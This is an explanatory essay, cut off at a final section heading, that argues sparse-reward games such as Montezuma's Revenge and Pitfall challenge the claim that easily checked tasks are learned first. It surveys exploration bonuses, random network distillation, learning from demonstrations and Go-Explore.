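# Exploration games with rare rewards as counterexamples to the claim that AI masters checkable tasks first

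## The claim about checkable tasks, and why a first success matters

Verifier's law is the claim that the easier it is to check whether a task has been done well, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Jason Wei named it in July 2025. Wei helped create the o1 model and the Deep Research product at OpenAI and later moved to Meta, according to Kim (2025), in *Key Ideas in AI in 2025*. Much recent experience fits the claim. Programs can check many answers in mathematics and computer code automatically, and AI has improved fast at both. A handful of video games do not fit it well. A computer scores them instantly and without error, yet for years the standard training methods made very little progress on them because a first success was so hard to reach.

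### The claim as Wei and Karpathy state it

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, begins by observing that some tasks take much longer to do than to check. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, while checking a filled grid is trivial. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Other tasks take much longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a novel diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it does any good takes years. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for instance by writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or thorough tests for a coding problem.

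The step from checking to training is short. A program that can check solutions can also hand out rewards for them, so an AI system can practise on the task. Wei concludes that the ease of training is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Verifiability, for Wei, has five parts:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
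2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Wei's reason is that neural networks can learn quickly under these five conditions. A network learns through many small adjustments to its internal numbers, called gradient steps, and the conditions let it take a lot of steps that each carry a lot of information. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five. As evidence, Wei points to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. Virtually all the popular ones of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and AI has solved most of them. I would be a little careful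 with that evidence.

Wei himself says that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so few hard-to-check benchmarks exist for comparison.

The law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and Wei does not say for whom. People win the games discussed here, so the games qualify in the ordinary sense of the words. The fifth condition also matters for games. Wei grants that most benchmarks do not meet it, since an answer is either right or wrong. Wei's remedy is to average the results over many examples, which gives a score that can take any value between zero and one.

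Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim in a post that Willison (2025) quoted on 16 November. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy compares AI with the computers of the 1980s. He argues that one could predict which jobs those computers would change by asking whether someone could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he would ask instead whether a machine can verify the result, because training can then optimize for it. He treats verifiability as the extent to which an AI can practise a task, which requires an environment that is "resettable" (the learner can start a new attempt), "efficient" (it can make many attempts) and "rewardable" (an automated process can reward each attempt). Where these conditions fail, progress depends on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from other training, and Karpathy attributes the "jagged"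 abilities of language models to this difference. Games meet these conditions, and an AI-written summary of a talk, which Karpathy posted in April 2026 and MarketNews reposted, lists them with mathematics and coding among the things that improve quickly.

All eight conditions on the two lists describe the task and its checker, and none concerns how often the learner currently gets anything right.

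### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives numbers called rewards for what it achieves. The agent chooses each action using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) defines a policy as a mapping from each situation to probabilities over the available actions. An episode is one complete attempt at the task. Training alternates between playing episodes with the current policy and adjusting the policy to make actions that led to reward more probable.

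Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to find it by trying things, which researchers call exploration. The simplest method is to add randomness. The agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest, but occasionally picks one at random. Osband and colleagues call this dithering. They point out that it wastes effort on actions the agent has good reason to think inferior, and that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of situations in the environment. Their alternative, deep exploration, lets an agent accept losses over a whole sequence of actions to gain information that arrives only at the end.

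How much this matters depends on how often the agent earns reward. A reward is sparse when most episodes by an untrained agent earn nothing. Random actions are then unlikely ever to produce reward, as Uber explains when introducing its work on Montezuma's Revenge, the best-known game of this kind. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) separates two problems an agent has to solve: finding a sequence of actions that leads to reward, and then remembering that sequence and adapting it to slightly different situations. OpenAI judged that finding the sequence was the harder problem in games like Montezuma's Revenge. To get the first key, the agent has to go down two ladders, use a rope, jump over a skull and climb up a ladder. The chance of doing all of this at random is the product of the chances of the separate moves.

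### Why an unbroken run of zeros changes nothing

Policy-gradient methods, a large family that includes the usual ways of applying reinforcement learning to language models, adjust the policy by a formula. Suppose that the agent plays N episodes, and that episode i earns a total reward R(i). For an action a in a situation s, write ∇ log π(a | s) for the direction in which to move the network's parameters so that the action becomes more probable. The basic update is

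g = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ R(i) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where the inner sum runs over the steps t of episode i. Spinning Up, OpenAI's introductory course, derives the underlying formula from the aim of maximizing expected reward. Every action in an episode gets a push toward repetition, and the reward of the whole episode sets the size of the push. If every R(i) is zero, then every push is zero and so is g. The policy that plays the next batch of episodes is the one that played the last batch, with the same small chance of success.

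Practical methods usually compare each attempt with the average score of its group, making better-than-average attempts more likely and worse ones less likely. When all attempts fail, the average is zero and no attempt differs from it, so the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. *POPE* (2026), a paper on training language models to solve hard problems, describes the update in that case as "exactly zero". *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that under four training methods, including its own, a problem contributes nothing to learning if none of the model's attempts is correct.

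*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this happening in a training run on a task far beyond the starting model's ability. An exact verifier correctly marked every attempt as a failure, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps before the engineers realized that the model could not learn from the run.

In a small task, an agent can learn from failure by avoiding whatever it just did. But where only one sequence of actions in a million wins, a failed attempt rules out just one of the million, so the agent learns very little. Penalizing failure does not change this much, since the penalty falls on nearly every attempt and gives the agent little reason to prefer one over another.

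Bad luck in sampling is only part of the problem. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a chain of states, each with four actions, where only the far end gives a reward. If the policy has less than a one-in-four chance of choosing the right action at every step, even the exact gradient, which would come from averaging over infinitely many episodes, shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. So a gradient close to zero can mean that the policy is nearly perfect or that it almost never reaches the reward.

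Wei's remedy for right-or-wrong scores, averaging them into a continuous reward, works only once some attempts succeed. A policy that wins 5 times in 100 then ranks above one that wins 3 times. If every attempt at a task has failed, the average is zero however many attempts are made, so averaging provides no continuous reward. An average over many different problems can be above zero because of the easier ones, but it gives no direct information about a problem on which every attempt failed.

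Finer grading can have the same problem if the grades depend on success. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a puzzle in which it had to find the way from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its arms. With ten arms of ten nodes each, the model never earned a reward under plain reinforcement learning or any of three more elaborate methods. One of those three grades each intermediate step by how much it changes the share of continuations that succeed, so when none succeed, every step gets a grade of zero. With three arms of three nodes, the model began at about 20% correct and learned the task under all four methods. Both versions used the same kind of check, but the model could sometimes solve the smaller one before training.

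*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes a tradeoff between training on human preferences and training on automatic checks. Training on preferences means estimating what people want from noisy judgments. Automatic checks remove much of the noise, but the main difficulty becomes exploring a huge space of possible answers in which rewards may be rare.

### One verifier and three learners

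For example, suppose a game has 20 steps, and the player chooses left or right at each one. Only one sequence of choices wins, and a program can check a finished sequence instantly and without error. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron et al., 2019) includes a test with this pattern, called deep sea. The agent descends through a grid one row at a time and earns the main reward only if it moves right at every row. Each move right also carries a small penalty, so the rewards along the way steer the agent away from the main reward.

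The first learner chooses at random, so it wins with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in 1,048,576 attempts. At a thousand simulated games a second, a win would take about 17 minutes. With 50 steps instead of 20, it would take about 36,000 years.

The second learner also guesses, but it gets feedback after each choice and can try again if the choice was wrong. It needs two tries per step on average, so about 40 in all, or 30 if it never repeats a wrong choice. Doubling the number of steps would double the tries it needs, but would raise the first learner's total to about a trillion attempts.

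The third learner, like the first, gets no feedback before the end, but it already picks correctly 90% of the time. Its chance of winning is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so it wins roughly once in 8 attempts.

The same program checks the finished sequence in all three cases. The second learner's task is arguably more verifiable, since feedback on each step comes close to Wei's fifth condition. But the other two learners face the same task with the same check, so verifiability can't explain why their waiting times for a first win differ by a factor of about 127,000.

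A theoretical study found a gap similar to the one between the first two learners. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had to carry out a chain of operations in the right order. With reward only for the final answer, it could learn short chains, but beyond a critical length the gradient for a nearly random policy became exponentially small. Training with feedback on the intermediate steps could get past that length. The network already knew how to perform each operation, so the barrier came entirely from combining them.

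### Reachability

Reachability is the chance that a learner, acting as it does now, has a first success within the attempts it can afford. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Hence

reachability = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. For a learner that changes only in response to reward this is a fair assumption, because before the first success it has nothing to respond to. In the 20-step game, with a budget of 1,000 attempts, the formula gives these values:

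| Correct choices at each step | One win in about | Reachability with 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 attempts | 0.1% |
| 60% | 27,351 attempts | 3.6% |
| 70% | 1,253 attempts | 55% |
| 80% | 87 attempts | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 8 attempts | over 99.9% |

Most of the change happens between 60% and 80%. A learner can get noticeably better at the individual steps without raising its final score, and then a further improvement of the same size makes the win easy to reach.

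Whether a task is reachable depends on the learner and its budget as much as on the task. As *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* acknowledges, algorithms designed to explore can solve the chain on which policy gradients fail, and the number of samples they need grows only polynomially with the chain's length. Osband and colleagues compared three agents in the deep sea test, and the one designed for efficient exploration was the one that kept learning as the grid grew to 50 rows. Such agents change their behaviour between attempts even before they earn the main reward, so their p does not stay fixed.

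Research on language models uses closely related quantities, including pass@k and coverage. Pass@k, which *POPE* uses to sort problems into easy and hard, is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a single problem, it is the formula above with k in place of N. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by how often a model gives a good response less than 1/N of the probability it has under a reference source of good responses. The paper proves that keeping this figure low is necessary and sufficient for success when one draws N responses and keeps the best. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a lower bound within its framework: even an algorithm that learns efficiently from reward data must draw more samples as the starting model's coverage gets worse, up to a limit set by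 the training objective.

### The games that test the claim

Four games combine easy checking with a rare first success. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are Atari games in which an agent has to get past a series of hazards before it scores. NetHack is a long dungeon game in which a single mistake can end the attempt. In Minecraft, the task is to dig up a diamond, which requires first making a series of tools. The game program registers the points or the diamond immediately, and researchers can restart the game at will and run many copies in parallel. That meets Wei's first four conditions and all three of Karpathy's. Atari allows something close to a controlled comparison, because the same simulator also runs games like Breakout, where a randomly moving paddle soon hits the ball and scores. If ease of checking alone decided how soon AI learns a task, AI should have learned Montezuma's Revenge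 at about the same time as Breakout. It took years longer, and language-model agents finished NetHack and Minecraft only in autumn 2026. The same difficulty has since come up in reinforcement learning on language models, in games unfamiliar to the agent, and in long tasks that agents rarely complete. Checking was good from the start in each case, so we need to explain where the first success came from.

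## Montezuma's Revenge: novelty bonuses and human demonstrations

Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game from 1984 in which the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid. The first level has 24 rooms full of ladders, ropes, traps and enemies. The player scores points by opening doors and collecting keys, gems and other objects.

### The first key

To reach the first key, the player must get past the ladders, rope and rolling skull described earlier. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists seven moves on this route, including a jump onto a raised platform. The player earns no points until it collects the key.

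*Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff et al., 2018) puts this chain at about 100 steps. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so there are 18^100 sequences of that length, a number with 126 digits. A great many of those sequences lead to the key, so it is much easier to reach than that number suggests. OpenAI found that uniformly random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. That is rare, but a computer that plays fast enough will still earn a first reward.

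### One algorithm, two games

In February 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, in *Nature*. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) described the task as learning a game like Breakout from only the pixels, the controls and the score. DQN is a neural network that estimates from the screen how much future reward each action will bring. It explores only by taking occasional random actions, a rule called epsilon-greedy. The developers used the same network design, settings and learning procedure for all 49 games they tried.

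On Breakout, DQN scored 401.2 points and a human player scored 31.8, according to *Nature DQN*, Papernotes' summary of the DQN paper. On Montezuma's Revenge, DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames of training, or about 39 days of continuous play, while average human players score about 4,700. OpenAI's *reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* notes that Montezuma's Revenge was the only game where DQN got 0% of the human score.

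The comparison is nearly controlled because the learning algorithm, amount of training, simulator and kind of check were the same for both games. Montezuma's Revenge also meets Wei's fifth condition, continuous reward, which requires only that the score rank good play above bad play. A defender of the law could object that Breakout gives points for every brick, while points in Montezuma's Revenge come later. But the score still ranks good play above bad, and the problem was that DQN's attempts all scored zero, so the score could not separate them.

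The two games do differ in other ways. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, point out that the screen does not show which doors the player has already opened, so the player needs some memory. Finishing the level also takes planning. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the points for them. These difficulties come after the first key, though, so they can't explain a score of 0.

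Rarity alone doesn't explain the score of zero either. Atari agents usually choose an action once every four frames, so 200 million frames are 50 million choices. At OpenAI's rate, a random player would have found the key about a hundred times. But DQN soon stops playing at random, and it can easily fail to learn from a single key among hundreds of thousands of steps without reward. Burda and colleagues similarly note that later agents reliably reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method. The early agents therefore failed partly because they didn't learn from rare successes, and stronger learning algorithms with more data fixed some of that problem.

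### Counting screens that almost never repeat

Researchers tried to get further with exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for new or surprising situations. The agent trains on the sum

r = e + β × i

where e is the reward from the game, i is the bonus and β sets how much the bonus counts. A long run of zeros from the game no longer leaves the agent with nothing to learn from, because i is positive wherever it meets something new.

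The simplest novelty bonus uses a count of the agent's visits to each situation. After N visits the bonus is 1/√N, so it shrinks as the situation becomes familiar. This works on a small grid, but on Atari almost every screen differs from all earlier ones by at least a few pixels, so almost every count stays at zero or one.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate they called a pseudo-count. They used a density model, a program that gives each screen a probability based on the screens it has seen so far. Write ρ for the probability of a screen and ρ′ for its probability after the model has trained on that screen one more time. If the model were really counting, with N̂ visits to this screen out of n̂ in total, then

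ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, suppose the model assigns a screen a probability of 0.1%. If training on the screen once raises this to 0.2%, the pseudo-count is about 1 and the screen is nearly new. If the probability rises only to 0.101%, the pseudo-count is about 100. Training on one screen also raises the probability of similar screens, so a familiar room still counts as familiar when the skull has moved a little.

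The bonus itself was

i = 0.05 × (N̂ + 0.01)^(−1/2)

with the weight β = 0.05 already included. This comes to 0.5 for a pseudo-count of zero, 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100.

A DQN-style agent with this bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames, a quarter of the original DQN's training. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, and the average was around 3,700, according to OpenAI. Bellemare and colleagues had also changed the learning rule so that rewards late in an episode affected earlier actions more directly. This change helped with or without the bonus, so the bonus was not the only cause of the improvement over 2015.

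### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Another way to measure novelty is to have a network predict what will happen next and reward the agent where the prediction is wrong. If φ(s′) is a list of numbers that describes the next screen, and φ̂(s′) is the network's prediction of that list from the current screen and action, the bonus is

i = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested an early bonus of this type on 14 Atari games. The bonus often sped up learning compared with epsilon-greedy play, but it lowered the score on Q\*bert. A later version, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), is meant to describe only the parts of the screen that matter to the agent. It learns this description by predicting which action the agent took between two screens (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods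 on the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2019).

Prediction can also fail because the outcome is random, in which case practice doesn't help and the bonus never fades. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing static and keeps watching because it can never predict the next picture. OpenAI demonstrated the problem by putting an agent in a maze with a television that played random channels.

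Montezuma's Revenge is deterministic, so an agent could score well by memorizing one long series of button presses. To prevent this, researchers often add "sticky actions", which repeat the agent's last action at random moments and ignore the new one. When the explorer stands at the edge of a room, it is then impossible to predict whether the next step will take it into the adjacent room. Burda and colleagues found that an agent given a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497.

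### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues kept the idea of rewarding prediction errors but changed what the network has to predict. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two networks. The target network f has random internal numbers that never change, and it turns each screen into an arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to reproduce that list. The bonus is the remaining error:

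i = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The target network always gives the same output for the same screen, so chance events in the game add no error of their own. The developers can also give both networks the same design, so the predictor can in principle match the target. Most of the remaining error then comes from too little training on similar screens, which is what a novelty bonus should measure. A predictor that copied the target too well would make the bonus disappear even on new screens, but this did not happen with ordinary training in a test on images of handwritten digits.

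The agents also counted points from the game only up to "game over", but counted the novelty bonus across attempts. A risky jump toward an unknown room therefore put less of the agent's expected reward at risk than if the bonus had also ended with the game.

Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, which is about a year of continuous play and ten times DQN's training. The average scores on three of the games were:

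| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Gravitar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 3,426 |
| Next-screen prediction error | 400 | 1,712 | 3,371 |
| RND | 8,152 | 1,859 | 3,906 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 3,351 |

RND was the first method to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the simulator's internal state. In a larger experiment that ran 1,024 copies of the game in parallel, the agents averaged about 10,000 points, and each run found 20 to 22 rooms. One of ten smaller but longer runs found all 24 rooms, finished the level and reached 17,500 points.

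Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, without rewarding them for the game's points. The agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and with the best settings four out of five runs reached 6,700 points at their peak. They picked up keys and opened doors because doing so led to screens they had not seen. I think this experiment matters most for verifier's law, because the agents repeatedly did what the automatic check rewards even though the check played no part in their training.

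A bonus for new screens did not solve the planning problem with the keys. The RND agent usually spent its keys on the first doors it came to, and rarely happened to save two for the end. Burda and colleagues concluded that their method handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long time. OpenAI also reported that small choices in the code determined whether an agent never left the first room or could finish the level.

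### Do the bonuses help on other games?

By 2019 many researchers treated a higher score on Montezuma's Revenge as progress in exploration generally. But the published agents differed in their learning algorithms, network designs and amounts of training, so it was hard to tell how much the bonuses contributed. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested several bonuses on the same agent, Rainbow, an improved descendant of DQN. They trained it for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and compared ICM, RND and two versions of the pseudo-count with plain epsilon-greedy exploration.

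On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-count bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points, while epsilon-greedy did badly and ICM was only slightly better. The newer RND bonus did no better than the pseudo-count from 2016.

On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, however, the bonuses made no visible difference, except on Gravitar, where epsilon-greedy was clearly ahead. Across all 60 Atari games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. Taïga and colleagues had tuned the settings on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual, so they tried again with settings tuned on five easier games and reached the same conclusion. Extending training on the hard games to a billion frames did not help either.

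Much of the apparent progress in exploration may have come from better agents. Some games were labeled "hard to explore" only because DQN failed on them, and Rainbow could do well on them with the same epsilon-greedy rule. The better agent could reach more of the rewards even though the game, its scoring and the exploration method had not changed.

Taïga and colleagues say in their 2019 version that their RND agent used only the bonus formula and left out other techniques that had been critical to the original result. The test therefore compares only the bonuses, and the complete RND system could still have been better than the complete 2016 system.

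Later bonuses did better on the wider set. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reports above-human scores on all eight games in its hard-exploration set, with a bonus called RECODE. With the same agent design, bonuses that measured only short-term or only long-term novelty had clear weaknesses. This time the agents played without sticky actions, which makes the games somewhat easier. Still, the result suggests that Taïga and colleagues found a weakness in the early bonuses, and that a better bonus on a strong agent can help on more than one game.

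### Learning from YouTube

Two projects in 2018 used a more direct method, in which a person showed the agent where to go. Aytar and colleagues at DeepMind used YouTube videos of people playing. A video doesn't record which buttons the player pressed, and its colours, size and timing differ from the simulator's. To compare the video with the simulator, they trained a network to represent screens in a way that ignores such differences.

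The network learned by guessing how far apart two frames of a video were, from "the same frame" to "21 to 200 frames apart". It also learned to match frames with the game's sounds, since events such as picking up a key make distinctive noises. Three unlabeled videos of each game were enough.

The researchers then took one more video and placed a checkpoint at every 16th frame. Writing φ for the network's description of a screen, adjusted so that identical screens have a similarity of 1, the agent received

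r = 0.5 if φ(agent's screen) · φ(checkpoint) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The agent had to pass the checkpoints roughly in order. The same learning algorithm without the video never earned a point in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent averaged 58,175 points when it was trained on both the checkpoint rewards and the game's own points. With the checkpoint rewards alone, it averaged 37,233, almost eight times the human average.

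The person in the video supplied a route, and the checkpoints turned it into frequent feedback. In the 20-step guessing game described earlier, this is like getting feedback after each choice instead of only at the end. Here too, most of the improvement was possible without the game's official score.

### Starting near the end of a demonstration

Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI trained an agent using a single recording of their own play, with the game's score as the only reward. They were novices, so they played with a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. In the recording, which lasted about 15 minutes, they scored 71,500 points.

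Their method relies on state restoring, which means returning the simulator to a saved moment. Training begins with the agent near the end of the recording, where it has little left to do. Once at least 20% of the attempts match the human's score from that point on, the starting point moves a little earlier. In the first room, for example, the agent starts right in front of the key and has to make one jump. Later it starts halfway up the ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope, and finally at the normal beginning of the game.

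In a chain of N choices with two options each, where one mistake ends the attempt, an agent that starts at the beginning needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward by chance. An agent that works backward has only one new choice to learn at each stage, because it already knows the rest. Each of the N stages takes on the order of N steps, for a total on the order of N². For N = 20, that is about 400 steps, compared with about a million.

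The real game took far more training: about 50 billion frames, 250 times as many as DQN, on 128 graphics processors over two weeks. The agent scored 74,500 points. It departed from the recording by picking up extra diamonds and using a key that reappears after a while, a feature Salimans and Chen had not known about.

That score depended on the game being predictable. With sticky actions the same agent averaged 10,000 points, and with a 1% chance of a random action it averaged 8,400. RND scored 8,152 when trained with sticky actions, so the gap between the two methods is much smaller than the gap between their headline scores. The demonstration gave the agent a complete path through a long stretch of the game, but the agent was much less able to recover when something pushed it off that path.

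Salimans and Chen could not find settings that made the method work for the whole of Pitfall or Gravitar, even though they could start the agent as close to a reward as they liked. They suspect that these games are harder to make out on the small, blurry screen the agent sees. To learn this way, the agent must succeed once and then be able to repeat that success from slightly different positions.

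### Where the game stands now

Agents have beaten the average human score since 2018, and Go-Explore, a method that saves promising game states and returns to them, later far exceeded it. Work in 2025 and 2026 has focused more on how quickly agents progress and how much help they need.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) addresses the problem of random outcomes. Its bonus is based on learning progress, so the agent is rewarded when its predictions improve and soon stops seeking out static. The paper reports that this agent began to score meaningfully on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

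*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reduces the number of decisions by having the agent choose among options, which are reusable behaviours that last for many steps, such as getting across a rope. The agent discovers options in the first room and can then reach the key in a handful of decisions instead of about 70. It can also use ropes and avoid skulls in rooms it has never seen, without further training. An agent choosing at random among useful behaviours has far fewer chances to go wrong, which directly addresses the exponential problem.

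Some recent methods still get a lot of help from their designers. *TopoExplore* (2026) reads the level, room, number of keys and explorer's position directly from the simulator's memory, and its settings favour situations with more keys. None of these results comes from a language-model agent.

The score is also a less reliable check than it seemed. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a previously undocumented bug, found while testing a search method, in one room of each level. If the explorer carries a key and touches the platform where the skull rolls, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room comes back after a delay, so an agent can repeat this forever and raise its score without getting any further. The researchers had to check the explorer's location and discard any attempt that used the bug.

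## Pitfall: penalties on the way to reward, Go-Explore and Agent57

Pitfall is a 1982 Atari game in which the player has 20 minutes to collect treasure in a jungle. The jungle has 255 screens, or rooms, and 32 treasures worth between 2,000 and 5,000 points each. Falling down a hole or tripping over a rolling log costs points, while crocodiles, scorpions and quicksand cost a life. The average human player scores about 6,463 points.

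### Why standing still looks best

An untrained agent in Montezuma's Revenge earns no reward, so it has nothing to learn from. In Pitfall, the agent loses points to holes and logs well before it can reach the first treasure, and it learns the wrong behaviour from these penalties. Uber calls such rewards deceptive, because an agent that maximizes them in the short term learns behaviour that does badly in the long term. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) notes that games of this kind may require hundreds of actions before the first positive reward.

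Suppose an agent that runs around loses 100 points per attempt on average and finds a 2,000-point treasure with probability p. Its expected score is 2,000p − 100, which is positive only if p is above 5%. If p is one in 1,000, running around scores −98 points on average, while standing still scores 0. A policy-gradient method will therefore make running and jumping less likely, which also makes the treasure harder to reach. With p at one in 1,000, the agent has a 63% chance of finding a treasure at least once in 1,000 attempts. If training cuts p to one in 10,000, that chance falls to under 10%. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, a series of attempts that all scored zero would leave p unchanged.

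Pitfall's score ranks attempts correctly, since an agent that stood still did play better than one that fell down a hole. Pitfall meets Wei's fifth condition, continuous reward, better than a game without penalties does, because its score separates bad attempts from slightly less bad ones. In this game, though, following that extra information leads the agent away from the treasure.

Reward clipping, a common shortcut in Atari training, makes this worse. Because scores differ so much between games, developers often count every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. A treasure in Pitfall then offsets only one penalty. In the example above, an agent that meets one penalty per attempt would have to find a treasure on practically every attempt before running around became worthwhile.

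*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) collected the results of 23 algorithms and variants from seven papers. The best average score on Pitfall was 0, which an agent can get by never moving. The algorithms included random network distillation, the novelty-bonus method that had beaten the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge. The agent that learned from YouTube videos had done well on Pitfall in 2018, but a person had shown it the route.

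### Detachment and derailment

A novelty bonus should help in Pitfall because it rewards the agent for exploring even when score penalties discourage it from moving. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that two faults kept the bonus from helping.

They call the first one detachment. For example, an agent may start between two long corridors. It explores part of the left one, then happens to wander into the right one and collects bonuses there for a while. Meanwhile its network changes, and the agent forgets how to reach the place where it stopped on the left. It has already used up the bonuses on the way there, so nothing leads it back, even though it would still earn large bonuses in the unexplored part beyond.

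The second fault is derailment: the random actions an agent needs to explore also stop it from getting back to the places worth exploring from. If an agent knows a 500-step route and acts randomly on 1% of steps, it completes the route without a random action in about 0.7% of attempts. Many random actions do no harm, but on a route over pits and crocodiles some are fatal. Less randomness makes the return more reliable, but then the agent hardly explores once it arrives.

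Some evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only when the object was there. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm got no reward in a billion frames, and a version with a count-based novelty bonus got none in two billion. Ecoffet and colleagues looked at 20 of the runs with the bonus, and in all of them the arm at some point grasped the object with both sides of the gripper. But in 18 of the 20, the arm could not reliably repeat the grasp. It grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it merely touched it, even though grasping was rarer and so carried a larger bonus.

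### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore, which a team at Uber announced in 2018, deals with both faults by keeping a list of the places it has reached. The list is called the archive, and each entry is a cell, meaning a group of similar situations. For every cell, the archive stores a saved state of the simulator and the sequence of actions that led there. The archive begins with only the start of the game. The program then repeats four steps:

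1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells it has visited less.
2. Return to that cell by restoring the saved state.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions. Each action repeats the previous one with a probability of 95%, so that the explorer keeps going in one direction for a while.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the program has reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, replace the old entry.

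The archive keeps every cell, so forgetting is no longer possible. Derailment is also impossible, because restoring a saved state involves no actions that could go wrong.

The basic version makes cells by shrinking the screen to a small, coarse greyscale picture, and screens that look the same after shrinking share a cell. If the picture is too detailed, almost every screen becomes its own cell, as happened with simple visit counts. If it is too coarse, different rooms merge. The program therefore keeps trying out new picture sizes on a sample of recent screens and scores each one by

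O = H / L, where L = √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

n is the number of cells that the picture size produces, T is the target number, and H measures how evenly the screens spread over the cells, with a maximum of 1. If n equals T, L is 1 and has no effect. If n is four times T, L is 2, which halves the score.

For most of the runs that restore states, the weight for choosing a cell is

W = 1/√(C + 1)

where C counts the exploration steps that have visited the cell. A cell with 3 visits has a weight of 0.5, and one with 99 visits has a weight of 0.1. This is nearly the same formula as the count-based novelty bonus. The difference is that a bonus has to change a network's behaviour before it can bring the agent back to a place, whereas Go-Explore simply starts there.

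This also explains why penalties do not stop the search. The program adds a new cell whether or not the explorer lost points on the way, and the weight W does not depend on the score. The score matters only when two routes lead to the same cell.

This first phase uses no neural network and learns no policy. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020), which applies the method to a different problem, describes the phase as essentially a biased random tree search that takes advantage of determinism. The phase produces a list of button presses that leads to a high score if the game behaves exactly as it did during the search.

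The second phase turns these lists into a policy. It uses Salimans and Chen's method of working backward from the end of a demonstration, but with recordings from ten separate searches instead of a human recording. Ecoffet and colleagues got the method to work on Pitfall, where Salimans and Chen had failed, after making several changes. One was to stop clipping rewards. They already knew from the search how large each game's rewards were, so they could rescale them and preserve the difference in size between the reward for a treasure and the penalty for hitting a log.

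### Sticky actions and the scores

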